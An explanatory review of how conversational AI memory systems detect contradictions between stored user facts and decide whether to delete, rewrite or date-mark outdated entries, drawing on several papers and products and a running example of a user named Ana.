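A detector judges one pair at a time, whereas someone comparing two memory systems wants a single number for each. Kim, Ka and colleagues (2024), in *Ever-Evolving Memory by Blending and Refining the Past*, use the mean contradiction probability. A classifier estimates the probability p that each pair of entries is contradictory, and the score is the average over all pairs. For a store M with N entries m₁ to m_N:

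C(M) = [2 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ p(mᵢ, mⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

Suppose Ana's memory store contains "lives in Leeds", "drinks coffee at work", "born in Cork" and "born in Dublin", which make six pairs. If the classifier gives the two birthplaces a contradiction score of 0.9 and every other pair 0.02, the mean is (0.9 + 5 × 0.02) / 6 = 0.167. The system then stores six unrelated facts, such as her sister's name and her shoe size, which brings the total to 45 pairs. If the new pairs also score 0.02, the mean falls about fourfold to (0.9 + 44 × 0.02) / 45 = 0.040, even though the store still contains both birthplaces.

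| Ana's store | Entries | Pairs | Mean probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two birthplaces and two other facts | 4 | 6 | 0.167 | 0.9 |
| The same store with six unrelated facts added | 10 | 45 | 0.040 | 0.9 |
| The first store with both birthplaces deleted | 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | Nothing to average, so no contradiction | None |

A system can therefore score better on this measure by storing a lot of unrelated detail or by deleting whatever might conflict. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a system that discarded contradictory entries scored better than theirs in one dataset but answered fewer questions correctly. A system can also lose some of the conflicting statements before scoring, as the memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested did to varying degrees.

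Nie and colleagues' rule, which takes the highest contradiction probability of any pair, gives a score that does not shrink as harmless entries accumulate, but each extra pair is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags one compatible pair in a hundred, and its errors are independent, it will report a contradiction in 36% of ten-entry stores that contain none, and in 99% of such stores with thirty entries.

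Both summaries depend on the underlying classifier. Kim and colleagues used a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI, a general NLI dataset. Nie and colleagues had tested a RoBERTa model trained on similar data, MultiNLI and image captions. It classified 77.4% of DECODE's test dialogues correctly, 16 points below the version trained on DECODE. Small differences between the mean scores of two memory systems are therefore weak evidence that one contradicts itself less.

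### How the comparisons multiply

Checking every pair in a store of N entries takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, so doubling the store roughly quadruples the work. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives 435 comparisons for 30 claims and 4,950 for 100. A store of 1,000 entries, which a talkative user might accumulate in a year, would need 499,500.

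A system can spread this work over time by checking each new entry against the existing ones as it arrives, which takes only N comparisons per entry. Most systems make even fewer by comparing the new entry only with similar ones. In *AMA* (2026), for example, a language model looks for contradictions between the user's latest message and the entries retrieved for it, after dropping those that seem irrelevant.

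*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* measures how much accuracy is lost by using such a filter. Of the 369,370 possible pairs among 860 passages, its similarity filter sent 617 to the language model and lost only one of the 211 passages that conflicted with another. The model missed more conflicts, with a recall of 78.7% and a precision of 95.1% on the pairs it received. The filter clearly works well for documents that give different answers to the same question. It is riskier for a user's memory, where it may never pair Ana's broken leg with her ride to work.

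### What a comparison of two entries misses

A detector that compares two entries at a time can miss a contradiction among three. Suppose Ana's store also records that she works in Leeds. She could live in Bristol and work in Leeds, perhaps from home, and either fact is compatible with cycling to work. All three together are not credible, because the cities are more than 150 miles apart. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) gives a purely logical example: a train arrives at 8 or at 9, it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9. He et al. prove that there are larger sets in which every pair is compatible but the whole set is impossible.

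Showing the model every statement at once takes less computation and is more accurate than comparing statements in pairs. Song and colleagues scored GPT-4o by macro-F1, which averages its F1 on consistent and inconsistent sets. On sets with logical conflicts like the one about the train, GPT-4o scored 0.493 when it compared pairs and 0.710 when it read the whole set. Calling every set inconsistent would have scored 0.416. Reading the whole set also scored higher, 0.926 to 0.566, on a dataset where each inconsistent set contained a contradictory pair. The pairs in that dataset held all the necessary evidence, so false alarms probably caused the low score.

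Models that reason at length before answering are much better at detecting contradictions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tests models on sets of contradictory statements about the relative positions of fictional places. GPT-4o noticed the contradiction in 15% of cases and the reasoning model o4-mini in 99%. The test included no consistent sets, so these figures do not measure how often o4-mini would report a contradiction where there is none.

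Noticing that a set of statements is inconsistent is easier than finding the faulty one. He and colleagues gave models about 30 claims and asked for the largest consistent subset. On claims based on small edits to Wikipedia, Claude Opus 4.6 kept only 57% of the valid claims. They then had the same model judge smaller groups, narrow each conflict down to the fewest claims that could not be true together, and delete one claim from each. This kept 97% of the valid claims. On simpler conflicts from FEVER, asking directly did slightly better, with 98% against 96%. The procedure aims to delete as few claims as possible and does not judge which of them are true.

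A detector that ignores dates makes a different kind of error, reporting Ana's move as a contradiction. *SKG-Eval* (2026), a method for evaluating long dialogues, adds a filter that separates a model's inconsistencies from changes that the user has authorised. Its diagnostic benchmark has only six specially written sessions, too few to estimate how often the filter errs. Even when a label is correct, the system must still decide what to do with the two entries, and some memory systems have tried NLI models for this too.

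Whether a detector reports a contradiction between conditional preferences depends on how the system worded the entries. If extraction shortens Ana's two drink preferences to "prefers coffee" and "prefers tea", reporting a contradiction is reasonable, and the store no longer contains the conditions that would resolve it.

Detecting implicit conflicts, such as the one between Ana's broken leg and her commute, also requires common sense. Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue*, tested a related ability with UC-Bench, a benchmark of 300 dialogues. In each dialogue, the user's latest message fits the earlier requests, openly revises them or silently conflicts with them. In one example, a user planning a trip for a wife and children later asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show.

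GPT-5.5 recognised 11% of the silent conflicts and Kimi K2.6 recognised 55%. The models often classified the conflicts as normal dialogue, although the histories averaged only about three turns and the models could see them in full. In another test, on a subset of the benchmark, 16 models simply replied to the user, and their replies acknowledged the conflict in 20% of cases on average. When asked directly to classify the message, the models recognised the conflict in only 25% of cases, so politeness did not cause most of the failures.

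Some of the low recall may reflect disagreement about what counts as a conflict, since parents do sometimes want an evening out. Training on such cases helps, however. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 2,487 synthetic examples that stated which requirements conflicted. It reached a macro-F1 of 79.5% across the three categories, compared with 72.3% for Kimi K2.6. The examples concern requests within a single task, so it is untested whether the same training would teach a detector to connect an injury in one session with a commute the user mentioned months before.

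## Updating memory when a user's facts change

When a new statement bears on an old entry, a memory system can keep both, keep one, drop both, or write a new entry from the two. The 2022 paper *Keep Me Updated! Memory Management in Long-term Conversations*, by Sanghwan Bae and colleagues, made this choice a research task. Its system combines the old memory with a summary of the session, and the resulting memory should lose no information, contain no contradictions and repeat nothing.

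"Keep Me Updated! Memory Management in Long-term Conversations" builds its dataset from CareCall, a set of Korean conversations in which a bot phones people to ask about their health, sleep and meals. Users mention things like physiotherapy, a few pounds gained or a quarrel with a son, and such facts change within weeks. Crowdworkers talked with an early version of the system for five sessions per episode, pretending that one or two weeks had passed between calls. Annotators corrected the system's replies and summaries, then chose which old and new sentences should stay in memory. The dataset has 7,665 sessions, but only 638 of them are fifth sessions. Its full episodes span five to ten weeks, compared with at most five weeks in Multi-Session Chat.

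### Four operations on a pair of sentences

Bae and colleagues assume that M and S are each free of contradictions and repetition, so the system only has to compare old sentences with new ones. For each pair, a classifier picks one of four operations.

| Operation | What stays | When it applies | Example from the data (old; new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | The old sentence | The old sentence already contains the new one | "Goes hiking every weekend"; "Goes hiking" |
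| REPLACE | The new sentence | The two are inconsistent, or the new one contains more | "Living alone"; "Being with daughter for a while" |
| APPEND | Both | Each adds something | "Has a dog"; "The dog likes carrots" |
| DELETE | Neither | The new sentence reports the end of a state that no longer matters | "Had sore throat"; "Throat is fully recovered" |

DELETE is unusual because it discards the new sentence even though that sentence is true. The researchers drop it because they think a note about a cured cold may prompt the chatbot to bring up the cold again, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one.

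An algorithm then combines the verdicts. Suppose Ana's store contains "lives in Leeds", "cycles to work", "drinks coffee at work" and "has broken a leg". In a sixth session she mentions four things, which the system summarises as "has moved to Bristol", "leg has healed", "drinks coffee" and "has adopted a cat". That makes sixteen pairs, and a sensible classifier would choose APPEND for all but three:

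- "Lives in Leeds" and "has moved to Bristol" get REPLACE.
- "Has broken a leg" and "leg has healed" get DELETE.
- "Drinks coffee at work" and "drinks coffee" get PASS.

The algorithm first removes every old sentence that received REPLACE or DELETE against any new sentence, along with every new sentence that received DELETE. This removes the sentences about Leeds, the broken leg and the healed leg. It then drops each remaining new sentence that received PASS against a remaining old one, which removes "drinks coffee". The next memory consists of "cycles to work", "drinks coffee at work", "has moved to Bristol" and "has adopted a cat". Because the REPLACE and DELETE removals come first, the algorithm never drops a new sentence for repeating an old one that it has already removed.

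A single mistaken REPLACE deletes an old entry, even if all the other verdicts favour keeping it. For example, if the classifier chooses REPLACE when Ana signs the lease in session 3, "lives in Leeds" is deleted before she has moved. After session 5, the rule that newer information wins would replace "born in Cork" with "born in Dublin", even if Dublin was the mistake. The commute is a different problem, because "cycles to work" and "has moved to Bristol" don't show where Ana works.

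The method also gets slower as the store grows. One comparison took about 80 milliseconds on the researchers' hardware, so checking three new sentences against 1,000 old ones would take about four minutes if the comparisons ran one after another.

### Why a contradiction detector is not enough

To train and test the classifier, three annotators labelled 2,749 pairs from the dataset. They chose APPEND for 44.6%, REPLACE for 37.0%, PASS for 13.3% and DELETE for 5.1%. A single annotator's label matched the majority's 87.5% of the time, a rough estimate of human accuracy on the task.

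PASS, REPLACE and APPEND resemble the three NLI labels, and Bae and colleagues tested how well NLI training prepares a model to choose among them. They trained one version of T5, a pretrained language model, on a general Korean NLI dataset. It chose PASS when the old sentence entailed the new one, REPLACE when the new sentence entailed the old one or the two contradicted each other, and APPEND when they were neutral. A second version was trained only on the labelled memory pairs, and a third on the NLI data and then the memory pairs. The table gives their accuracy on 300 test pairs and an F1 score for how closely the resulting memory matched the one annotators would have kept.

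| Training data | Correct operation | F1 of the resulting memory |
|---|---|---|
| General NLI | 71.5% | 84.6 |
| Memory pairs | 83.7% | 88.0 |
| General NLI, then memory pairs | 84.1% | 88.7 |

The NLI model could not output DELETE, which accounts for about 5 points of its errors. Much of the rest comes from pairs such as "planning to see a doctor" and "went to the hospital". These don't contradict each other, since a person can do both, but anyone keeping notes would replace the plan with the visit. Deciding whether a note is out of date requires knowing how events usually unfold. The model learned some of this from the memory pairs, and adding NLI data to them made almost no difference, since the gap between 83.7% and 84.1% is smaller than the variation between training runs.

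About 1% of the pairs fitted none of the operations. For example, "Back hurts but hasn't seen a doctor yet" and "receiving physiotherapy at the hospital" are inconsistent if they are both kept, but dropping either one loses information. The best entry would be a new sentence about physiotherapy for back pain. The annotators labelled such pairs "FUSION", and the researchers left them out of the data. They also noticed that some entries depend on others. If a user's gastroenteritis clears up, "the doctor banned alcohol, meat, and flour" should be removed too, although no new sentence mentions it.

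### Updating raised memorability but not consistency

The researchers then put the classifier into a working chatbot and compared it with an otherwise identical one that chose APPEND for every pair, and so kept every sentence it had written. On 60 test episodes, the two had nearly the same perplexity in the second session (3.74 with updating, 3.73 without). By the fifth session, the updating chatbot had the better (lower) perplexity, 3.94 versus 4.05. The difference is small, but it grew with each session, as one would expect if outdated sentences were accumulating in the other chatbot's memory.

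In the more informative test, crowdworkers held 155 episodes of five sessions each (775 sessions in all), each episode with one of three chatbots: one without memory, one that only added to its memory, and one that updated it. After each session, they rated their agreement with five statements from 0 to 100. Bae and colleagues standardised the ratings to cancel out differences between strict and generous raters, so a score of 0 is roughly a rater's average.

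| Statement about the chatbot | No memory | Only adding | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| It remembered what I said before (memorability) | −1.31 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| I would like to chat with it for longer (engagingness) | −0.46 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| It sounded like a human (humanness) | −0.24 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| It was consistent throughout the conversation (consistency) | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| It understood the context and responded coherently (coherence) | −0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

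The chatbot that updated its memory scored higher on memorability than the one that only added to it. The difference was statistically significant and was largest in the last two sessions. The updating chatbot led 1.03 to 0.38 in session 2, trailed slightly in session 3 (0.43 to 0.50), and led again in session 4 (0.72 to −0.20) and session 5 (0.24 to −0.67). Consistency and coherence did not differ significantly between any of the chatbots.

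A developer who relied on consistency ratings would conclude that updating memory achieves nothing, even though consistency is what one would expect it to improve. The chatbot without memory of earlier sessions was rated almost as consistent as the others. A chatbot that never mentions the past cannot contradict it, and raters asked about "the conversation" may have considered only the one they had just finished. When a chatbot brought up something that was no longer true, raters seem to have taken it for forgetfulness and lowered its memorability rating instead. Memorability ratings do reflect the problem, but they cannot distinguish an agent that has forgotten the new fact from one that never stored it.

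### Rewriting the old fact and the new one together

The "FUSION" cases were rare in CareCall, but information is lost in other cases too. Kang, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Generation-Based and Emotion-Reflected Memory Update*, point out that if a system deletes both "I have COVID" and "I am completely cured of COVID", it no longer knows that the user ever had it. REPLACE similarly loses the trip when "I am back in Korea" replaces "I am traveling in Europe". They instead have a language model write a new sentence from both, in this case "I traveled to Europe".

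KEEM is a dataset built with GPT-4 from Korean conversations of up to four sessions on topics including work, education and health. GPT-4 first added the user's emotions and their causes to the existing summary of each session, then merged the summary into the memory. Finally, it excluded memories that did not match the dialogues.

For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4 apply Bae and colleagues' four operations to 50 memories from the original conversations. Human raters scored the accuracy of the updates from 0 to 2, giving the rewritten memories 1.86 and those updated with the operations 1.60. They preferred the rewritten memories in 76% of comparisons. GPT-4 found far fewer contradictions between the sentences of each memory with either method than with simply accumulating summaries. The operations achieved this partly by discarding information, and they scored poorly on a measure of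 how many of the dialogue's keywords survive in memory.

Kang and colleagues also wrote a fifth session for each test, in which the speakers discuss something that has changed, and gave seven language models the different memories. All seven had the lowest perplexity with the rewritten memory and the highest with the operations. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, for example, scored 6.99 with rewriting, 8.70 with accumulation and 10.50 with the operations. Accumulation did better than the operations, contrary to Bae and colleagues' finding that updating beats accumulation.

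The two experiments favor different kinds of memory. People rarely bring up an old sore throat again, so a system loses little by forgetting it. Kang and colleagues' fifth sessions deliberately return to earlier subjects, and a memory that records only "I am back in Korea" helps little in a conversation about the trip. Kang and colleagues also used a prompted model rather than a classifier trained for the operations, which may have made the operations look worse.

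The comparison also favours rewriting because the two methods did not work from the same notes. The rewritten memories retained more keywords than the accumulated summaries, even though accumulation discards nothing. Kang and colleagues explain that the original summaries had left out important information, while GPT-4 had consulted the dialogues when it added emotions and causes. Part of rewriting's advantage therefore comes from better notes, not from how they are updated.

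Rewriting also introduces new errors. In a manual check of 70 updated memories, 6 contained mistakes that GPT-4's final check had missed. One memory described a son as a high school student who had now entered a university physics department. In another case, a user who had chosen Damyang as the next travel destination mentioned having been to Jeonju, and the model wrote that Jeonju was the next destination. At that error rate, if errors are independent, a memory that changes five times has a 36% chance of acquiring at least one. Kang and colleagues also found that the model sometimes deleted unrelated content, and an explicit instruction not to do so only partly solved the problem.

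*DyadMem*'s update instructions apply the same idea more cautiously. Before merging entries, the model must list every separate item in them, and it must include every item that still holds in a new entry. Each new entry also lists the old ones it replaces. When a state ends, the model must delete the entry that recorded it. If a state continues, the model must keep its original start date rather than replace it with the date of the latest session. Kim and colleagues' system for blending and refining memories takes a similar approach.

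### Keeping the old fact and marking it

A system can also keep the old fact and record that it no longer holds. The graph version of Mem0, which Chhikara and colleagues described in 2025, does this. It never deletes a link such as "lives_in" but marks it invalid when it lapses, so that the system can still reason about the past. The plain version of Mem0 does delete old facts. Its four operations are ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NOOP. UPDATE adds complementary information to an existing entry, DELETE removes an entry that the new fact contradicts, and NOOP changes nothing. Bae and colleagues also have a DELETE operation, but theirs removes both the old and the new sentence.

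*Agent Zero Memory*, a paper from a competitor of the commercial memory system Zep, describes Zep's graph as "bi-temporal", meaning that it records both when a fact was true and when the system learned it. When a new fact contradicts an old one, Zep gives the old link in the graph an end date instead of removing it. If Ana says in June that she moved in April, such a system can record both dates and answer a question about where she lived in March. This takes a series of model calls for every incoming message. Chhikara and colleagues, also competitors, found that Zep used more than 600,000 tokens to process one LoCoMo conversation, about 23 times the conversation's length.

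Mem0 has since dropped all of these operations except ADD. *Platform*, Mem0's guide for developers moving to the version released in April 2026, explains that if a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the store keeps both cities, each with its place in time, and retrieval is supposed to rank the current one higher. Mem0 says it made the change because overwriting sometimes erased key details and deletion sometimes removed information needed to answer later questions. For example, a system has to remember New York to understand a user who mentions "my old neighborhood."

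Mem0's new version improved from 79.5% to 93.6% on the knowledge-update questions of LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about a simulated user's past sessions. These 78 questions involve facts that change in a later session, and the improvement amounts to about eleven of them. The same release also changed Mem0's retrieval method, adding keyword and entity matching to embedding comparison, so the improvement can't be attributed to ending deletion alone.

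On BEAM, a benchmark with histories of one million and ten million tokens, the system scored 65.0% on knowledge updates and 35.7% on resolving contradictions at the one-million-token length. The contradiction score was its lowest in any of the ten categories. Keeping both statements with their dates helps when a fact has changed, but it does not resolve a contradiction like the one between Ana's two birthplaces.

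An add-only store also depends heavily on retrieval to tell past from present. In announcing its Temporal Reasoning feature, Mem0 concedes that agents can fail because they remember "too much in the same tense", so that an old city and a current one appear equally active. The feature gives each memory a time signature and reorders results by whether the question concerns the past, present or future. Another recent change gives facts stated by the agent the same weight as facts from the user. This is useful for statements like "I've booked your flight", but risky for suggestions the user never took up, which HABIT-Bench warns about.

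Between deletion and full retention lies gradual weakening. In *FadeMem* (2026), each entry has a strength v, and a contradictory newer entry reduces it according to the time between the two:

v_old becomes v_old × exp(−ρ × clip((τ_new − τ_old) / W, 0, 1))

Here τ_new and τ_old are the dates of the two entries, W is a window in days, ρ sets how strong the effect is, and "clip" limits the fraction to between 0 and 1. Suppose W is 30 days and ρ is 1. If Ana reports her move two months after mentioning Leeds, "lives in Leeds" falls to 37% of its strength. If she misstates her birthplace and corrects it the next day, the wrong entry keeps 97% of its strength. The formula suits facts that become outdated over time, but it barely weakens an entry that the user quickly corrects, even though a quick correction is strong evidence that the entry is wrong.

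### Letting the newest fact win

If a memory store keeps every fact, the system must choose between old and new versions when it answers a question. The simplest rule is to use the latest entry. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tested such a rule on FactConsolidation, a task in the benchmark MemoryAgentBench. The task presents a long list of numbered facts, some of which contradict earlier ones, with explicit instructions that newer facts have higher numbers. Even so, on the longest lists, of 262,000 tokens, the best published memory system answered only 54% of the simple questions correctly, while the older Mem0 answered 18% and Zep 7%.

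Reddy and Challaram have a language model read the ten retrieved facts and list every one that answers the question. A line of ordinary code then picks the answer with the highest number. On the longest lists, this method reached 82% with GPT-4o-mini and 93% with GPT-4o.

The paper's original title was *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, but a further comparison showed that this advice mattered little. The comparison kept the step that lists the candidates and let the language model, instead of code, pick the newest.

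| Method (GPT-4o-mini) | Average over four list lengths | Longest lists |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the retrieved facts and answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| Model lists the candidates, then model picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| Model lists the candidates, then code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

The model could find the highest number well enough once it had a clean list. It had trouble when it had to find the relevant facts, ignore what it had learned in training, apply the rule and write an answer all at once. The direct method also ran with more randomness in its output, so the list does not account for all of the difference.

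FactConsolidation is an easy case for a recency rule because it is designed so that the newest fact is always the right answer, which isn't guaranteed in conversations. On 45 knowledge-update questions from LongMemEval, with session dates in place of numbers, the rule answered 26 correctly and the direct method 29, a difference that could easily be chance. The rule missed five questions that the direct method got right. One asked for the user's previous status, and the rule returned the current one. Another required combining facts over a period. The other three were yes-or-no questions, which the rule answered with a fact instead of yes or no.

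*MoM* (2026) applies recency more selectively. When two retrieved messages are similar but have different dates, a language model decides whether they give different values for whatever the question asks about. If they do, the system uses the dates to drop the earlier message. This can remove a fact that is still true. If Ana asks what she usually drinks, the model could treat an earlier "coffee at work" and a later "tea at home" as different values, and the system would drop the message about coffee.

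Yang and colleagues criticise such rules more generally. They tested strict recency on 121 cases in which a user's habit changes back and forth, and argue that it keeps only the latest phase and loses the overall pattern. A system also has to detect a conflict before it can apply any rule, and a detector that looked for opposite wording found only 18.1% of the conflicts in their set of memories.

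One could instead train a model to recognise which version of a fact is current. *Supersede* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for identifying the version that has replaced the others. Earlier work of this kind mostly rewarded correct final answers or relevant evidence.

### What deletion costs

Suppose Ana has told the agent that she has moved from Leeds to Bristol. The designs differ in what they can tell her afterwards.

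| What happens to "lives in Leeds" | Store after the move | "Where do I live?" | "Where did I live before?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system deletes it (Bae and colleagues' REPLACE) | Bristol | Bristol | No answer |
| The model rewrites it (KEEM) | "Moved from Leeds to Bristol" | Bristol | Leeds |
| The system marks it invalid (Zep, Mem0's 2025 graph version) | Bristol, and Leeds as a past home | Bristol | Leeds |
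| The system leaves it beside the new fact (Mem0 since April 2026) | Both, with dates | Bristol, if retrieval ranks it first | Leeds, if retrieval finds it |
| The system keeps it, but the newest fact always wins (Reddy and Challaram) | Both, with dates | Bristol | Bristol, which is wrong |

Deleting an outdated entry such as "lives in Leeds" prevents the system from retrieving it by mistake. It also keeps the store small, whereas an add-only store grows for as long as the user keeps talking. But deletion is safe only if nobody will ask about the old fact later and the system has identified the change correctly. Bae and colleagues' best classifier chose the wrong operation for about one pair in six. An entry deleted by mistake can be recovered only from the original conversation, which some systems don't keep. Memobase, one of the systems that *Agent Zero Memory* compares, deletes the raw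 messages once it has processed them.

Bae and colleagues' experiment is the cleanest evidence for deleting outdated facts, because the two chatbots differed only in how they updated their memory. However, the chatbot that kept everything stored plain sentences without dates, so it would hold both "had sore throat" and "throat is fully recovered" with nothing to show which came first. Deletion beat this approach, but the experiment did not test it against a memory that labels old facts as old. Mem0's before-and-after scores favour keeping old facts, but they also reflect several other changes. On present evidence, the better default is to keep the old fact and clearly mark it as old, since a wrong label is easier to repair than a missing entry.

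The clear exception is when a user asks the agent to forget something, because marking the entry as old is then not enough. The instructions in *DyadMem* allow for this case by permitting a deletion without a replacement.

These designs do little to handle changes that the user never states. In Chao and colleagues' tests of such changes, most memory systems scored below 10%.

### How ChatGPT and Claude revise what they remember

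The newer version of ChatGPT's memory is closest to rewriting. Its background process takes the date into account, so it can also revise an entry when the user has said nothing new. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for takeaway food after returning from Singapore. With a stale memory, ChatGPT recommends places open at 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore, while the new version looks near the user's home in California. A planned trip is the easy case because it has an end date, unlike Ana's broken leg.

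Users can also correct ChatGPT themselves by telling it that something is wrong or outdated, or by editing the memory summary or an individual saved memory, depending on which version they have. According to OpenAI, the option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less but leaves the original source in place.

Removing a fact takes more work because it may be stored in several places. Deleting a chat may not delete a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat, so the user has to delete both. The user also has to remove the fact from the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. If Ana corrects her address in the summary, the model could still receive an old email about her flat in Leeds. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

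Anthropic says on its help page that if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, "your next conversation already knows". It also gives each project, a separate workspace for related chats, its own memory. This keeps work and private life apart, but if a user mentions a new address inside a project, the change may not reach the memory that Claude uses elsewhere, which would still hold the old address.

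SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reports that users have been able to view, edit or delete Claude's memories by topic since August 2026. Claude does not store sensitive subjects, including health concerns, unless the user turns on a setting. This protects privacy but can make Claude's memory less accurate. If a broken leg counts as a health concern, Claude could remember that Ana cycles to work but, by default, not store the broken leg that stops her from cycling.

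## Six criteria for judging a stored memory

A developer can delete an old fact about a user, rewrite it or mark it as old, and needs some way to decide which of the resulting memories is best. The mean contradiction probability measures only one quality of a memory. In *Ever-Evolving Memory by Blending and Refining the Past*, Kim and colleagues evaluated their own system, CREEM, with that score and two other measurements. A language model rated each memory on six criteria, and a question test checked whether the memory still held the facts that had changed.

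### How CREEM writes and removes entries

Many systems write new entries from the latest session alone, so the new entries mₛ depend only on that session's dialogue Dₛ:

mₛ = f(Dₛ)

CREEM also gives the model memories from before the session, Mₛ₋₁:

mₛ = f(Dₛ, Mₛ₋₁)

Kim and colleagues call this blending. It resembles a running summary, except that CREEM keeps separate entries and changes only the ones it retrieves.

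The process runs on every turn of the conversation. ChatGPT first writes a question about the speaker, prompted mainly by the last message. A retrieval model then uses the question to fetch five items from the stored memories and the current dialogue. From these, ChatGPT writes two new entries and gives each one a label:

- "New" means that the entry has no counterpart in the store, and nothing is removed.
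- "Redundant" means that the entry repeats a stored one. ChatGPT merges the details and names the old entry for removal.
- "Updated" means that something has changed. ChatGPT writes down the new state and names the outdated entry for removal.

The system deletes the named entries and adds the new ones, and ChatGPT then replies to the user with access to the new entries. For example, Ana might say in a sixth session that her leg has healed. If the search fetches "has broken a leg", ChatGPT might write "broke a leg but has recovered", label it "Updated" and have the old entry removed.

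Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an outdated entry stays in the store if the search doesn't find it. "Cycles to work" could easily be such an entry after Ana breaks her leg.

They also counted the labels in 50 dialogues from each of two datasets. In Multi-Session Chat, 56% of the new entries were "New", 25% "Redundant" and 20% "Updated". In Conversation Chronicles, a set of multi-session dialogues that ChatGPT wrote from storylines, the shares were 53%, 30% and 17%. Nearly half of the new entries led to a deletion. Kim and colleagues say this confirms that the step works properly, but they counted only how often ChatGPT chose to delete, and nobody checked whether it chose well.

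### The criteria and their definitions

According to Kim and colleagues, a good memory tracks changes and resolves conflicts between old and new information. They call the three criteria that cover this "evolutionary" and the other three "fundamental".

| Criterion | Group | A high score means that the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Evolutionary | Connects information across sessions and accurately reflects how details about the speaker changed |
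| Consistency | Evolutionary | Contains no contradictory or conflicting information about the speaker |
| Sophistication | Evolutionary | Goes beyond direct, one-dimensional information from the conversation |
| Relevance | Fundamental | Relates closely to the speaker and contributes to the conversation |
| Concreteness | Fundamental | Gives substantial, specific and precise information |
| Diversity | Fundamental | Covers varied information about the speaker |

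The first version of Kim and colleagues' paper, posted in March 2024, had a seventh criterion, conciseness, which penalized repetition and unnecessary detail. They dropped it in the April version.

The scoring method is adapted from G-Eval, in which a language model rates a text by following written evaluation steps. In each run, ChatGPT received one criterion with its steps, the dialogue from all the sessions and the memory, and returned a score from 1 to 5. Because its answers varied, the final score was the average of 20 runs. Averaging reduces random variation, but it would not remove a steady bias, such as a tendency to give fluent prose higher scores.

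### Two memories of Ana

The criteria are easier to assess on a small case. Suppose that one system has stored this after Ana's five sessions:

*Lives in Leeds and has signed a lease on a flat in Bristol. Cycles to work but has broken a leg. Drinks coffee at work and tea at home. Has given both Cork and Dublin as her birthplace.*

Another system has stored this:

*Ana enjoys a fresh start. She has left Leeds for Bristol and given up coffee for tea, and she still cycles to work despite a broken leg. She was born in Dublin.*

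The sessions support every statement in the first memory, but most of the second is made up. Ana has signed a lease but has not said that she moved, she still drinks coffee at work, and she cannot cycle to work with a broken leg. The author assigned the scores in the table as an illustration, without using a judge model.

| Criterion | First memory | Second memory | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | 4 | 2 | The first sets each change beside the fact it affects; the second gets the changes wrong |
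| Consistency | 3 | 5 | Only the first contains two birthplaces |
| Sophistication | 2 | 4 | Only the second describes Ana's character |
| Relevance | 5 | 5 | Both are entirely about Ana |
| Concreteness | 5 | 4 | Both name places and habits, but "enjoys a fresh start" is vague |
| Diversity | 4 | 4 | Both cover home, travel, drinks and birthplace |
| Average | 3.8 | 4.0 | |

The second memory scores slightly higher overall, even with a low mark for integration. A more forgiving judge would widen the gap, since several of the errors are easy to miss in a well-written paragraph. Any single score is debatable, and a strict judge might not count the two birthplaces as a conflict, because the memory reports only what Ana said. But the first memory gets no credit for being true under any other criterion.

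### Three measurements of the same memories

The March version compared CREEM with two earlier systems, SumMem, the note-taking model that came with Multi-Session Chat, and ReBot, which came with Conversation Chronicles and summarises each session with a small language model. Kim and colleagues tested the last sessions of 50 episodes from each dataset, by which time a sizeable memory had built up.

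| Criterion | Conversation Chronicles: SumMem | ReBot | CREEM | Multi-Session Chat: SumMem | ReBot | CREEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | 3.16 | 4.01 | 4.05 | 3.44 | 3.86 | 4.02 |
| Consistency | 4.11 | 4.50 | 4.64 | 3.95 | 4.11 | 4.19 |
| Sophistication | 2.59 | 3.57 | 3.86 | 3.02 | 3.52 | 3.88 |
| Conciseness | 3.72 | 3.90 | 3.95 | 3.25 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Relevance | 3.85 | 4.51 | 4.61 | 4.09 | 4.23 | 4.40 |
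| Concreteness | 3.10 | 4.01 | 4.00 | 3.82 | 3.97 | 4.01 |
| Diversity | 3.24 | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.72 | 4.00 | 4.07 |

The three systems finish in the same order in 13 of the 14 comparisons, and in the fourteenth CREEM trails ReBot by 0.01. CREEM may be better on every criterion, but it is at least as likely that the judge formed a general impression of each memory that influenced every score. Either way, readers learn little more about these systems from seven criteria than they would have from one. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model writing the memories, because ChatGPT wrote CREEM's memories and much smaller models wrote the others.

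The April version added a fairer comparison system, GPT-CareCall, which applies the delete-and-replace operations of *Keep Me Updated! Memory Management in Long-term Conversations*. With it included, the measurements no longer agreed. On one dataset, GPT-CareCall had the lowest mean contradiction probability of any system by session 5 (0.124, against 0.192 for CREEM), but it answered fewer questions about changes. On the other dataset, the judge gave it 4.69 for consistency but only 3.44 for diversity.

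Deletion explains this pattern well because it removes some answers along with the conflicts, as in the experiment by Kang and colleagues.

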